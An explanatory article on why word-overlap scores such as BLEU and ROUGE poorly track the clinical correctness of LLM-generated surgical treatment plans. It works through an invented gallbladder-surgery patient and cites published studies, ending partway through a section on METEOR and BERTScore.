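# Evaluating LLM-generated surgical treatment plans: BLEU, ROUGE and clinical correctness

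## What a surgical treatment plan must get right

A surgical treatment plan is a written decision for one patient on whether, how and when to operate, and on what to do or avoid before and after. Researchers now ask large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and write responses to written requests, to produce such plans. To evaluate a generated plan (the candidate plan), researchers often measure how much wording it shares with one that a clinician wrote (the reference plan). The usual scores for this are BLEU, which came from machine translation research, and ROUGE, which came from summarisation research.

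A surgical treatment plan is clinically correct if it is appropriate and safe for the particular patient, whatever its wording. To judge how well a score tracks correctness, we first need to know what a plan contains and which mistakes in it could hurt someone.

A clinician or researcher gives the model a request and a patient record containing the history, drug list, allergies, blood results and imaging reports, and the model returns text. In *SurgeryLLM*, Ong, Obey and colleagues (2024) split the work into four tasks: finding missing investigations, flagging abnormal results, recommending the next step under national guidelines, and drafting the operative note. They tested a model on these tasks for three simulated heart patients, with and without retrieved guideline passages. With the passages, the model followed the guideline in recommending bypass surgery over stenting for the patient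 with coronary disease. Without them, it gave a vague answer or none. Three simulated patients are too few to show how often a model gets this right, and the models are old. The split is still useful because a good recommendation depends on first reading the record correctly.

### Three outputs that share the name "plan"

The narrative preoperative plan is the most detailed of them. In *CataractSurg-80K*, Meng, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test set for cataract surgery in which each recommendation includes a summary of the findings, the type and power of the replacement lens, a surgical technique, risk alerts and aftercare instructions. They scored the models' recommendations with BLEU and ROUGE-L, among other measures. Because such a plan is written in prose, two surgeons who agree on every decision may word it quite differently.

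A tumour board is a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on treatment for a patient with cancer. Its recommendation is usually shorter and more general than a preoperative plan. It covers whether to aim for cure and which treatment to give first, which may not be an operation. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of liver, bile duct and pancreas cancers, 77 of the 107 board decisions were for chemotherapy. The models agreed with the board in roughly 60 to 70% of cases, but because most of the decisions were about drugs, this is weak evidence of how well the models choose operations.

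Other researchers use "plan" for an ordered list of operative steps. *Surgical Action Planning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has models predict the surgeon's next action from videos of gallbladder removal, choosing from five labels such as dissection or vessel clipping. *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses gastric bypass, which its source data divide into 11 phases and 45 steps. These lists don't cover allergies or the patient's regular drugs. Their safety depends on which steps they include and in what order. In gallbladder removal, for example, a widely endorsed standard called the Critical View of Safety requires the surgeon to verify specific anatomical conditions before cutting the cystic duct, the tube that drains the gallbladder.

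Evaluators therefore have to state which of these outputs they scored, because a measure that works for step labels may not work for prose.

### The parts of a narrative plan

A narrative plan opens with the indication, which is the reason for operating or not operating on this patient, and then names the procedure. Models have done worse on the procedure. *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery* (Salman, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test on 90 written cases that measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for whether to operate was 0.415 for ChatGPT-5 Pro and 0.587 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for which kind of operation it fell to 0.146 and 0.245. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the gap between the two questions matters more than the figures themselves. Where the body part is one of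 a pair, the plan must also name the correct side, because a single wrong word in a long text may lead the surgeon to open the healthy knee.

Timing covers both the date and the urgency of the operation, and it affects other parts of the plan. For patients on the anticoagulant apixaban, for example, the UK Clinical Pharmacy Association sets out which doses to omit before planned surgery. If the operation has to happen within hours, the advice is instead to stop the drug and wait at least 12 hours after the last dose, or 24 if possible.

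The anaesthetic part of the plan names the type of anaesthesia, the monitoring, and whether the patient goes to a ward or to intensive care afterwards. *An exploratory study of large language models in preoperative anesthesia assessment* (Ping, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with a panel of five senior anaesthesiologists on 41 heart patients facing other kinds of surgery. DeepSeek matched the panel's type of anaesthesia in 36 cases, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.285. All three models recommended general anaesthesia in at least 85% of cases, and a model can often match a panel by giving the most common answer nearly every time. The models also recommended too much invasive monitoring. ChatGPT recommended an arterial pressure line for all 41 patients.

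The plan should next name each drug to stop or avoid, with an instruction for each and times for stopping and restarting any drug the patient must stop. It should then state what the team will do if the preferred treatment proves impossible or the patient declines it. The ranking of these alternatives is part of the decision. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, ran two small models on a hospital notebook computer for 17 real patients. One of them, gemma-3-12b, included the board's full first-line treatment in its answer for 10 patients but ranked it first for only 6.

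Follow-up is the last part of the plan, and clinicians can miss things here too. For one of the 17 patients, gemma-3-12b's output included an incidental finding on a staging scan that nobody had yet checked, and the board amended its recommendation. A reference plan written before then would not have included the finding.

### An invented patient

One invented patient serves as the example throughout. The patient is due for a planned laparoscopic cholecystectomy (keyhole removal of the gallbladder) and takes apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to stroke. Years ago, the patient had anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, to cefazolin, an antibiotic that anaesthetists often give just before an incision to prevent infection. Kidney function and body weight are normal.

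Both drugs raise a contraindication, a fact about the patient that makes a treatment unsafe or inadvisable. An absolute contraindication rules the treatment out, whatever the expected benefit. A relative contraindication raises the risk, but the clinician may still go ahead if the benefit is large enough or a precaution lowers the risk. Previous anaphylaxis from cefazolin is, for planning purposes, an absolute contraindication to giving it again. Apixaban is less simple. *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* states that absolute contraindications to anticoagulants are very rare and mostly temporary, and that a high risk of bleeding is not in itself an absolute contraindication. It lists surgery as a possible contraindication whose importance depends on the type of procedure. The patient should normally take apixaban, but not on the morning of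 the operation, so a plan that mentions the drug also needs to specify the timing.

The same recommendations class cholecystectomy as an operation with low bleeding risk, so the patient takes the last dose two days before surgery and restarts the drug one day after. The UK Clinical Pharmacy Association gives the same schedule in terms of missed doses. Before low- or moderate-risk surgery, the patient omits three doses, two on the day before and one on the morning of surgery. Thrombosis Canada's guidance, as summarised in *Continuous vs interrupted direct oral anticoagulants for minimal bleeding-risk surgical procedures*, also stops the drug for one day before such procedures.

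With an evening dose at eight and an operation at eight in the morning, that schedule leaves a gap of 36 hours. Stopping 48 hours ahead means the patient misses one more dose. This is slightly cautious about bleeding and leaves the patient without protection against stroke for a little longer. It is a defensible instruction for this patient, but not the only correct one. The UK guidance advises clinicians to tell patients how many doses to omit, because a count of days or hours can cause confusion about when to stop. The instruction "omit three doses" in a candidate plan would be correct, even though it shares no words with "48 hours".

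The figure also depends on the anaesthetic. Under the UK guidance, patients omit five doses before a spinal or epidural injection, a gap of 60 to 67 hours, because bleeding there can press on the spinal cord. If a candidate plan replaced general anaesthesia with a spinal and changed nothing else, its 48-hour gap would be too short. An evaluator who marks each line separately could miss this.

### The errors an evaluation must catch

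| Error | What goes wrong | Example for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The plan lacks a decision it needs | No mention of apixaban |
| Reversal | The plan gives the opposite of the right instruction | "Give cefazolin" |
| Wrong order | The actions are right but the sequence or timing is not | Operate, then stop apixaban |
| Unsupported addition | The plan contains a fact or instruction with no basis in the record | "Continue insulin", for a patient without diabetes |
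| Sound in general, wrong for this patient | The plan gives standard advice that a fact in the record rules out | "Take apixaban every day without a break" |

Evaluations need to count omissions and reversals separately. *SurgPace* (2026), which concerns descriptions of surgical scenes and not treatment plans, has a five-point clinical audit scale that scores a detail 0 if it is "contradictory or absent". Grouping the two may be acceptable when describing an instrument, but in a treatment plan they have different consequences. If the plan doesn't mention cefazolin, an anaesthetist who checks the allergy list will probably catch the problem, whereas a written instruction to give the drug makes harm more likely. *SurgPace* also scores unsupported content on a separate scale, which is worth borrowing because a plan can contain every correct decision and still add a dangerous one.

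Errors in the order of steps are easy to overlook because every expected step is present. Li and colleagues describe the leak test in a gastric bypass, which checks the new join. The team places a tube in the stomach, clamps the bowel, injects dye and looks for leaks. If they inject the dye before clamping the bowel, it escapes downstream and the test is worthless, even though a checklist would show all four steps as done.

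Some unsupported statements begin as misreadings of the patient's record. In the study by Buhr and colleagues, a model mistook a tissue sample from a diagnostic examination for an operation that had left tumour behind. Later recommendations may follow sensibly from such a mistake, which makes it hard to spot without checking the record.

The same study has the clearest cases of advice that ignored the individual patient. The models sometimes overlooked earlier radiotherapy, though it was in the documents they received and can change what further treatment a patient can safely have. They also recommended additional treatment after surgery for some patients without risk factors and omitted it for some who had them. Board members judged answers potentially hazardous, meaning that following them could directly or indirectly harm the patient, in 25 of 93 ratings for gemma-3-12b and 14 of 83 for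 gpt-oss-20b. These are counts of ratings, with several raters per patient, and both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the rates should not be applied to other systems. The kind of error is harder to dismiss, because a reader who knows the guideline but has not seen the record would find nothing wrong with the advice.

### The reference plan

For the invented patient, the reference plan has 20 words, without capitals or punctuation so that the counting stays simple:

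> perform laparoscopic cholecystectomy under general anaesthesia do not give cefazolin because of previous anaphylaxis stop apixaban 48 hours before surgery

The plan has three critical items, meaning treatment decisions that make the whole plan unacceptable if they are wrong or missing: the procedure, avoiding cefazolin, and stopping apixaban in time. The apixaban item is deliberately looser than the plan's wording, so the 36-hour schedule also satisfies it. General anaesthesia is in the plan but isn't critical, although switching to a spinal would change how early apixaban must be stopped.

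A real plan would also give the indication, a replacement antibiotic, a date for restarting apixaban and the follow-up. A candidate that added these correctly would be a better plan, but much of its text would not match anything in the reference.

Evaluators still use references for practical reasons. Meng and colleagues tested eight models on 777 cases, producing 6,216 recommendations. At five minutes each, a surgeon would need more than 500 hours to read them. A program can compare them all with their references in far less time, and it returns the same scores on every run. Clinicians have to supply or check each reference only once. Ping and colleagues convened a panel to settle the answers for 41 patients, then used those answers to mark three models, and they could have marked a fourth without taking any more of the panel's time.

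## Calculating BLEU and ROUGE for a plan

BLEU and ROUGE were both created to save readers' time. Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu, researchers at IBM, published BLEU in 2002 so that developers of translation software could check each new version quickly and cheaply. They tested it on five sets of Chinese-to-English translations, three from commercial programs and two from people. BLEU had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of judges who read only English and 0.96 with those of judges who also read Chinese, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. These correlations are based on only five data points, and it was not hard to tell a 2002 program's translations from a person's.

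Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, applied the idea to summaries. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference's yearly test of summarisation systems would take over 3,000 hours of work. Human judges at that conference had marked how much of a human-written summary each system's summary covered. Lin compared each system's average mark with its average ROUGE score and found that the agreement depended heavily on the task. For 100-word summaries of one document, ROUGE-2 correlated with the marks at 0.84 in the 2001 data and 0.99 in the 2002 data. For 100-word summaries of several documents, ROUGE-L's correlations were only 0.49, 0.62 and 0.50 in three successive years.

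These correlations concern averages over many texts, so they are weak evidence that the score of any single text is reliable. The judges were rating translation quality and coverage in texts that would not be used to guide surgery.

### The formulas

BLEU is built on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference:

> pₙ = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the candidate

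Matches are "clipped", which means that an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "stop" once, the candidate "stop stop stop stop" has a single-word precision of 1/4, whereas without clipping it would be 1.

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, since a model could write the two words it was surest of and leave out the rest. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty (BP), which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

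> BP = 1 if c is at least r; otherwise BP = e^(1 − r/c)

The usual version, BLEU-4, multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words:

> BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU-1 uses only p₁, and BLEU-2 uses p₁ and p₂.

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Each can be a recall, a precision or an F1, which combines the two:

> recall = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference
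>
> precision = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the candidate
>
> F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

*Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* (Hou, Bert and colleagues, 2025), a study of radiation oncologists' letters, gives an example. The reference is "I love machine learning" and the candidate is "I like machine learning very much". "Love" and "like" count as different words, so three words match. ROUGE-1 recall is therefore 3/4, precision is 3/6 and F1 is 0.6.

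ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of matching n-grams. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates have the same ROUGE-2 because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L distinguishes them, with 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

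### Three candidates for the gallbladder patient

The reference is the 20-word plan for the patient who takes apixaban and has had anaphylaxis from cefazolin. Candidate A leaves out the allergy and orders the drug:

> perform laparoscopic cholecystectomy under general anaesthesia give cefazolin stop apixaban 48 hours before surgery

Candidate B is safe, but its author uses the shorthand of a busy ward:

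> elective lap chole under ga cefazolin contraindicated prior anaphylaxis hold apixaban two days preoperatively

Candidate C is the reference with one word changed, so that the patient starts apixaban 48 hours before surgery instead of stopping it:

> perform laparoscopic cholecystectomy under general anaesthesia do not give cefazolin because of previous anaphylaxis start apixaban 48 hours before surgery

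All 14 words in Candidate A occur in the reference, as do 11 of its 13 pairs of neighbouring words. The other two pairs, "anaesthesia give" and "cefazolin stop", occur where A skips words in the reference. "Give cefazolin" matches because the reference contains "do not give cefazolin". Longer n-grams are more likely to span one of these two gaps, so precision falls as n rises.

| Length of run | Runs in A | Found in the reference | Precision |
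|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 14 | 14 | 1.000 |
| 2 words | 13 | 11 | 0.846 |
| 3 words | 12 | 8 | 0.667 |
| 4 words | 11 | 6 | 0.545 |

The product of the four precisions is 0.308, and its fourth root is 0.745. A has 14 words and the reference has 20, so A's brevity penalty is e^(1 − 20/14), or 0.651. BLEU-4 is 0.745 × 0.651 = 0.485.

For ROUGE-1, the 14 matching words give a recall of 14/20, a precision of 14/14 and an F1 of 0.82. For ROUGE-2, the 11 matching pairs give a recall of 11/19, a precision of 11/13 and an F1 of 0.69. All 14 words of A occur in the reference in the same order, so the longest common subsequence has 14 words and ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1.

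The same steps give the other two rows. B shares only "under", "cefazolin", "anaphylaxis" and "apixaban" with the reference, and no two of these words are adjacent in both texts. In C, the only n-grams that don't match the reference are those containing "start", so its precisions are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17. C has no brevity penalty.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
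|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: orders cefazolin | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| B: safe, reworded | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0 |
| C: starts apixaban | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The only safe plan of the three comes last on every score.

### Choices that change the number

These figures apply only to lower-case text with punctuation removed, scored against one reference without stemming or smoothing. Software packages use different settings, often without displaying them.

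The first step is tokenisation, which splits the text into the units to count. Suppose candidate A began with a capital letter, ended with a full stop attached to "surgery" and used the American spelling "anesthesia". If the program treats these three words as different from those in the reference, A's BLEU-4 drops from 0.49 to 0.32, although the plan is the same. Lower-casing the text and splitting off punctuation would fix the first two mismatches, but someone would still have to standardise the spelling.

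The effect is smaller in machine translation but still large enough to matter. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's output for 12 language pairs, changing only how the text was prepared. BLEU changed by up to 1.8 points on the 0–100 scale, more than many of the improvements published at the time. To address this, Post wrote SacreBLEU, a program that takes the raw text and applies its own fixed tokenisation to both candidate and reference.

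Stemming reduces words to a common root, so that "stopping" matches "stop". *CiteBench* (2022), a test of generated citation text, found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about three points after a switch from one software package to another, mainly because one of the two stemmed by default. Stemming would not help candidate B, since "hold" and "stop" have no common root.

Smoothing matters most for short texts, in which long matches are rare. BLEU-4 uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any term is zero, so without smoothing, a candidate with no matching four-word run scores zero. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a paper on generated computer code, gives the example of a candidate that matches a seven-token reference except for the middle token. It scores zero because every run of four tokens includes the middle one.

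Smoothing methods replace the zeros with small positive numbers, whose size depends on the method. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares the alternatives. SacreBLEU's default, which *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) describes as exponential decay, replaces the first zero match count with a half, the second with a quarter and the third with an eighth. This gives candidate B a BLEU-4 of 0.03. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) found several smoothing methods in use in a single research field. One of them adds one to the counts for all runs longer than a single word, which gives B 0.07 and raises A slightly, from 0.485 to 0.500.

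Software bugs can have a larger effect than any of these methods. According to *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021), some older versions of NLTK, a popular Python toolkit, dropped the zero precisions and took the geometric mean of the rest. For B, only the single-word precision would remain, giving a score of 0.19.

With ROUGE, the choice between recall and F1 can change which plan scores higher. Candidate A has a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82. A rambling 60-word plan that contained 16 of the reference's 20 words would score higher than A on recall (0.80) but much lower on F1 (0.40). The conference for which Lin tested ROUGE used recall, which was reasonable because its summaries had set lengths. Treatment plans usually have no set length, and adding words to a plan can never lower its recall. Most researchers now report the F1 of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.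 *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, notes that this convention has no empirical basis.

Lin defined two versions of ROUGE-L, which can give different scores for a plan of more than one sentence. One is for single sentences. The other is for whole summaries, and it compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the matches. Suppose a candidate contains the reference's three instructions word for word but puts the one about apixaban first. ROUGE-L is 1 if the program splits the plans into sentences, but 0.70 if it treats each plan as a single string, because the longest common subsequence is then only 14 words.

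An evaluator with many plans also has to combine the results. The original BLEU adds up the matches and lengths across the whole collection, then calculates one score from the totals. If A, B and C were one model's plans for three patients, this method would give 0.47, while the average of their separate scores is 0.45. The pooled score doesn't show that one plan scored zero. Evaluators interested in individual patients need the separate scores, even though BLEU was designed for collections.

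Adding references usually raises BLEU, because an n-gram counts if it occurs in any of them. In Post's example, an English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Lin's ROUGE package compares the candidate with each reference separately and keeps the best score. It repeats this with each reference left out in turn and averages the results.

Some authors multiply BLEU and ROUGE scores by 100, so a BLEU of 49 is the same result as a BLEU of 0.49. A "three-point" improvement nearly always means 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

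### What a report must state

Few published scores come with enough detail for others to reproduce them. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers often copied BLEU scores from earlier work and compared them with their own without knowing how the earlier text was tokenised. Even those who used SacreBLEU often left out the line of settings it prints to make scores reproducible. For ROUGE, *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) tried to reproduce published results from publicly available models and came within half a point for only one of them.

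For a set of surgical plans, a reader needs to know:

- which program and version produced each score
- how it handled case, punctuation, spelling and stemming
- for BLEU, the longest n-gram and the smoothing method
- for ROUGE, whether the figure is recall, precision or F1, and whether the program split the plans into sentences
- how many references each plan had, and who wrote them
- how many plans the authors scored, how they chose them, and whether they averaged the scores or pooled the counts
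- the scale

Two lines are enough to report most of this, for example: "BLEU-4 per plan, then averaged; SacreBLEU 2.5.1, lower-cased, 13a tokeniser, exponential smoothing, one reference. ROUGE F1 from rouge-score 0.1.2 with Porter stemming; scale 0–1." The 13a tokeniser is the standard one at the annual machine translation conference. Publishing the plans themselves is even better, because others can then rescore them with any settings.

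For *SurgWound-Bench*, Xu, Tsilimigras and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 700 photographs of surgical wounds from social media and had surgeons label each for features such as redness, infection risk and urgency. One of the benchmark's two tasks is to write a report on the wound. GPT-4o drafted the reference reports from the photographs and labels, and surgeons corrected them. The team scored eight systems with BLEU-1, BLEU-2, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which measures how similar the numerical representations of two texts' words are. Their own system, WoundQwen, came first on all five metrics, with a BLEU-1 of 0.457 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.612.

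The paper's section on metrics names these scores but does not give their settings, so some of the results are hard to interpret. GPT-4o had the lowest BLEU-1 of the eight systems, 0.160, but the fourth-highest ROUGE-1, 0.412. If that ROUGE-1 is an F1, many of GPT-4o's reports must have been much shorter than the references, because only the brevity penalty can push BLEU-1 below half of the F1. If it is a recall, reports that were far too long would explain the figures equally well. Without the settings, someone trying to improve the model's reports can't tell from these scores whether to make them longer or shorter.

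*SurgWound-Bench* also treats the high scores as a sign of "clinical coherence". Unlike the general models, WoundQwen was trained on reports of this kind, so it could have learned their phrasing. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, which test clinical judgement more directly, WoundQwen predicted the right level of urgency for 82% of wounds but identified none of those that needed emergency care. The other models' hit rates on these emergencies were 0, 50 or 100%, so the test set probably had only two such wounds, too few to estimate how often the system would miss an emergency. Still, the system uses the predicted urgency as an input when generating its report, and the report scores did not reflect the problem.

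### Why no fixed value means "good"

In *KeyCap3D*, Supriyanto, Supriyanto and colleagues (2026) call a BLEU-1 score above 0.4 satisfactory for medical reports and one above 0.5 excellent. Their model, which writes descriptions of brain tumours from MRI scans, scored 0.536 on 20 test samples, which is excellent by that standard. From its BLEU-2 score of 0.397, they conclude that the model can produce "clinically accurate and relevant two-word sequences".

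Supriyanto and colleagues cite the original BLEU paper for the satisfactory level, but that paper is about translating news and sets no threshold for medical text. Their inference from BLEU-2 to accuracy fails on the one sample they print in full. The reference places dead tissue in the right parietal and frontal lobes, while the generated description places it in the right parietal and occipital lobes. Most of the words match, but one of the lobes is wrong, and they still list this among the findings that the model identified correctly.

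Applied to the gallbladder patient, the same thresholds would make candidate A excellent, with a BLEU-1 of 0.65, and candidate B unsatisfactory, with 0.19.

No better threshold is available, because the value also depends on the number of references and the kind of text. In the original BLEU paper, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two, for the same translations. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that write chest X-ray reports, cites BLEU-4 values of about 0.10 for one model and 0.134 for another. KeyCap3D's BLEU-4 was 0.233, but its references all cover the same few topics in much the same phrases, which makes their wording easier to predict, so the score doesn't show that it is twice as good at reading scans.

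A score is more informative when compared with others from the same cases, references and settings, which should include a baseline that needs no skill. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* recommends several baselines for summaries, such as copying a document's first three sentences. For surgical plans, a natural choice is to use the same sentence for every patient having the operation. "Perform laparoscopic cholecystectomy under general anaesthesia" contains nothing about this patient's drugs or allergy, yet its ROUGE-1 F1 against the reference is 0.46, about twice that of candidate B. Its BLEU-4 is only 0.10, entirely because of the brevity penalty, since every run of words in it matches the reference.

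## Why an unsafe plan can outscore a safe one

Candidates A and C would endanger the gallbladder patient, yet they scored far above candidate B, the safe plan written in ward shorthand. Five features of overlap scores can produce a ranking like this. A better similarity measure would lessen the effect of some but not others, so they need separate explanations.

### A missing warning costs only its length

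BLEU and ROUGE give every word the same weight, so "not" and "anaphylaxis" in the reference plan count no more than "of" and "hours". The penalty for an omission therefore depends on how many words are missing, regardless of what they mean.

Suppose a candidate copies an N-word reference but drops m of its words. It matches N − m of the reference's words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1 − m/N. Every word it does contain is in the reference, so its precision is 1. Putting both into the formula for F1 gives:

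> F1 = 2(1 − m/N) ÷ (2 − m/N)

If a plan omits m of the reference's N words but otherwise matches it, its word-overlap F1 score falls short of 1 by m ÷ (2N − m). When m is small compared with N, this loss is about half the share of words missing.

Candidate A lacks six of the reference's 20 words, so its F1 is 0.82. Real narrative plans can run to hundreds of words, and at that length the same omission would lower F1 much less. The table assumes that the candidate has the same two gaps as A and copies everything else.

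| Words in the reference | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.985 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Leaving the allergy out of the 400-word plan lowers its F1 by less than 0.01, the same drop that leaving out six words about visiting hours would cause.

The same pattern appears in real clinical notes. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) took 40 reference notes from a public collection of doctor–patient conversations, introduced one defect at a time, and scored each damaged note against its original. Deleting a modifier, such as a dose or a side, lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.007 on average. Deleting a random 15% of the words lowered it by 0.081, as the formula predicts for m/N = 0.15. By the same formula, a drop of 0.007 corresponds to deleting about 1.4% of the note. The team works for a company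 that sells note-writing software and is promoting its own grading method, but anyone can repeat this part of the arithmetic.

### A reversed instruction can cost one word

Candidate C differs from the reference by a single word. When a candidate replaces k of N words with words that aren't in the reference, its ROUGE-1 recall and precision are both 1 − k/N. C therefore scores 0.95, and a 400-word plan with the same mistake would score 0.9975.

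A harmless replacement lowers the scores as much as a harmful one. Changing "start" to "hold" in C would make the plan correct but leave its BLEU and ROUGE scores the same, because neither word occurs in the reference.

Deleting "not" lowers the score even less. A candidate that copies the reference except for the instruction "do give cefazolin because of previous anaphylaxis" lacks one word and adds none, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.97. The correct plan with "hold" scores 0.95.

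The same applies to "left" and "right", and to "48 hours" and "8 hours". When Gupta and colleagues changed the patient's sex in 30 notes to contradict the chart, ROUGE-1 fell by 0.004.

### Correct wording may share no words with the reference

Candidate B scores low for a different reason. Clinicians have several names for most operations and drugs, and an overlap score treats each name as a separate word. Eliquis, for instance, is the brand name for apixaban. "Hold Eliquis for two days preoperatively" shares no words with "stop apixaban 48 hours before surgery", though a surgical team would act on them in much the same way.

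Rewording lowers F1 more than omission does. Leaving out a phrase lowers only recall, while rewording it also lowers precision because the new words don't match the reference. Suppose a candidate copies the reference's instructions on the operation and apixaban but words the allergy warning differently: "never give cefazolin given earlier severe allergic reaction". It has the same 14 matching words as candidate A, plus six new ones that make it safe. Its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.70, against 0.82 for A. Their BLEU-4 scores are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49, but only because A is short enough to incur the brevity penalty.

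Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, had a language model rephrase chest CT reports from seven report-writing systems while keeping the findings, then scored both versions against the original references. General-purpose text scores, including BLEU and ROUGE, fell by 1 to 49%, depending on the score and the system. Nobody independently checked that the rephrased reports kept their meaning, so some of the drop may reflect real changes in content.

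### Steps can change places almost for free

ROUGE-1 ignores word order. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) reports that shuffling the words in summaries did not change their ROUGE-1 scores. A more realistic error is a correct sentence in the wrong place. Gupta and colleagues moved a sentence from the plan to the patient's history in 28 notes, and ROUGE-1 did not change.

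BLEU measures word order only within runs of up to four words. Suppose a 400-word plan for a gastric bypass contains the leak-test steps "clamp the bowel" followed by "inject dye", and a candidate plan copies it but swaps those steps, which ruins the test. Only runs that cross an edge of a swapped step fail to match. These are three two-word runs, six three-word runs and eight four-word runs, so BLEU-4 is still 0.99. ROUGE-L compares the order of the whole text, but it loses only the shorter of the two swapped steps, which is two words in 400, so it scores 0.995.

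Translation researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2006, when Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

### The patient is not part of the calculation

The problems so far concern how a score compares two texts. A further one would remain even if the comparison were perfect.

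*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) defines an evaluation metric for generated text as a function of the reference and the candidate. Such a metric does not use the patient's record, but whether a plan is contraindicated depends on the patient. Giving cefazolin is routine for most people having this operation and dangerous for someone with previous anaphylaxis. If one patient of each kind had the same reference and the same candidate, any metric of this kind would give both the same score, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

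The score can therefore register a contraindication only if the reference states it. Suppose the clinician who wrote the reference had overlooked the allergy and written only 12 words:

> perform laparoscopic cholecystectomy under general anaesthesia stop apixaban 48 hours before surgery

Candidate A scores higher than the original 20-word plan, which contains the warning, even though A would injure the patient and the original plan avoids the clinician's mistake. Both include all 12 words of the new reference, but A adds only two words, "give cefazolin", while the safe plan adds eight and so has lower precision. ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.92 for A and 0.75 for the safe plan, and BLEU-4 is 0.70 for A and 0.47 for the safe plan.

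More careful references would help with omissions like this one, but no reference can list everything a patient must not have. The gallbladder patient will need pain relief, and paracetamol is an ordinary choice, but ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone about to restart apixaban. If the reference doesn't mention pain relief, adding "give paracetamol after surgery" to the plan lowers the score by the same amount as adding "give ibuprofen after surgery".

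### What METEOR and BERTScore repair

A defender of automatic scoring could accept these criticisms of BLEU and ROUGE but argue that evaluators should use a measure that compares meanings. The two usual candidates are METEOR and BERTScore.

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, kept the idea of matching single words but made the matching more flexible. If a word has no exact match, METEOR looks for one with the same stem, then for a synonym in a dictionary. The result depends on the single-word precision P and recall R, with much more weight on recall, and on how scattered the matches are:

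> F-mean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)
>
> METEOR = F-mean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matches)³)

A chunk is a series of matched words that appear next to each other and in the same order in both texts. Fewer chunks mean a smaller penalty.

With exact matches only, this formula gives 0.95 for candidate C, 0.72 for A and 0.10 for B. If the dictionary also paired "prior" with "previous" and "hold" with "stop", B would rise to 0.29 and still come last. A general dictionary is unlikely to link "chole" to "cholecystectomy". Swapping two steps in a 400-word plan raises the number of chunks from one to four, but the resulting order penalty is less than 0.000001.

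BERTScore replaces word matching with vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Zhang and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

1. A language model, originally one called BERT, turns every word or word fragment in both texts into a vector. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "stop" has a slightly different one in each sentence.
2. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every reference word with every candidate word. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.
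3. For each reference word, the program takes the most similar candidate word. The average of these similarities is the recall. The same calculation starting from the candidate's words gives the precision, and F1 combines the two.

Synonyms no longer count as complete mismatches, which is an improvement, but how well this works for medical shorthand depends on the model. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) used a related method that represents a whole phrase as one vector. A medically trained model gave "CHF" and "congestive heart failure" a similarity of 0.74, while two other models gave 0.20 and 0.27. However, the medical model also gave 0.77 to "bladder" and "head-and-neck", which are different parts of the body.

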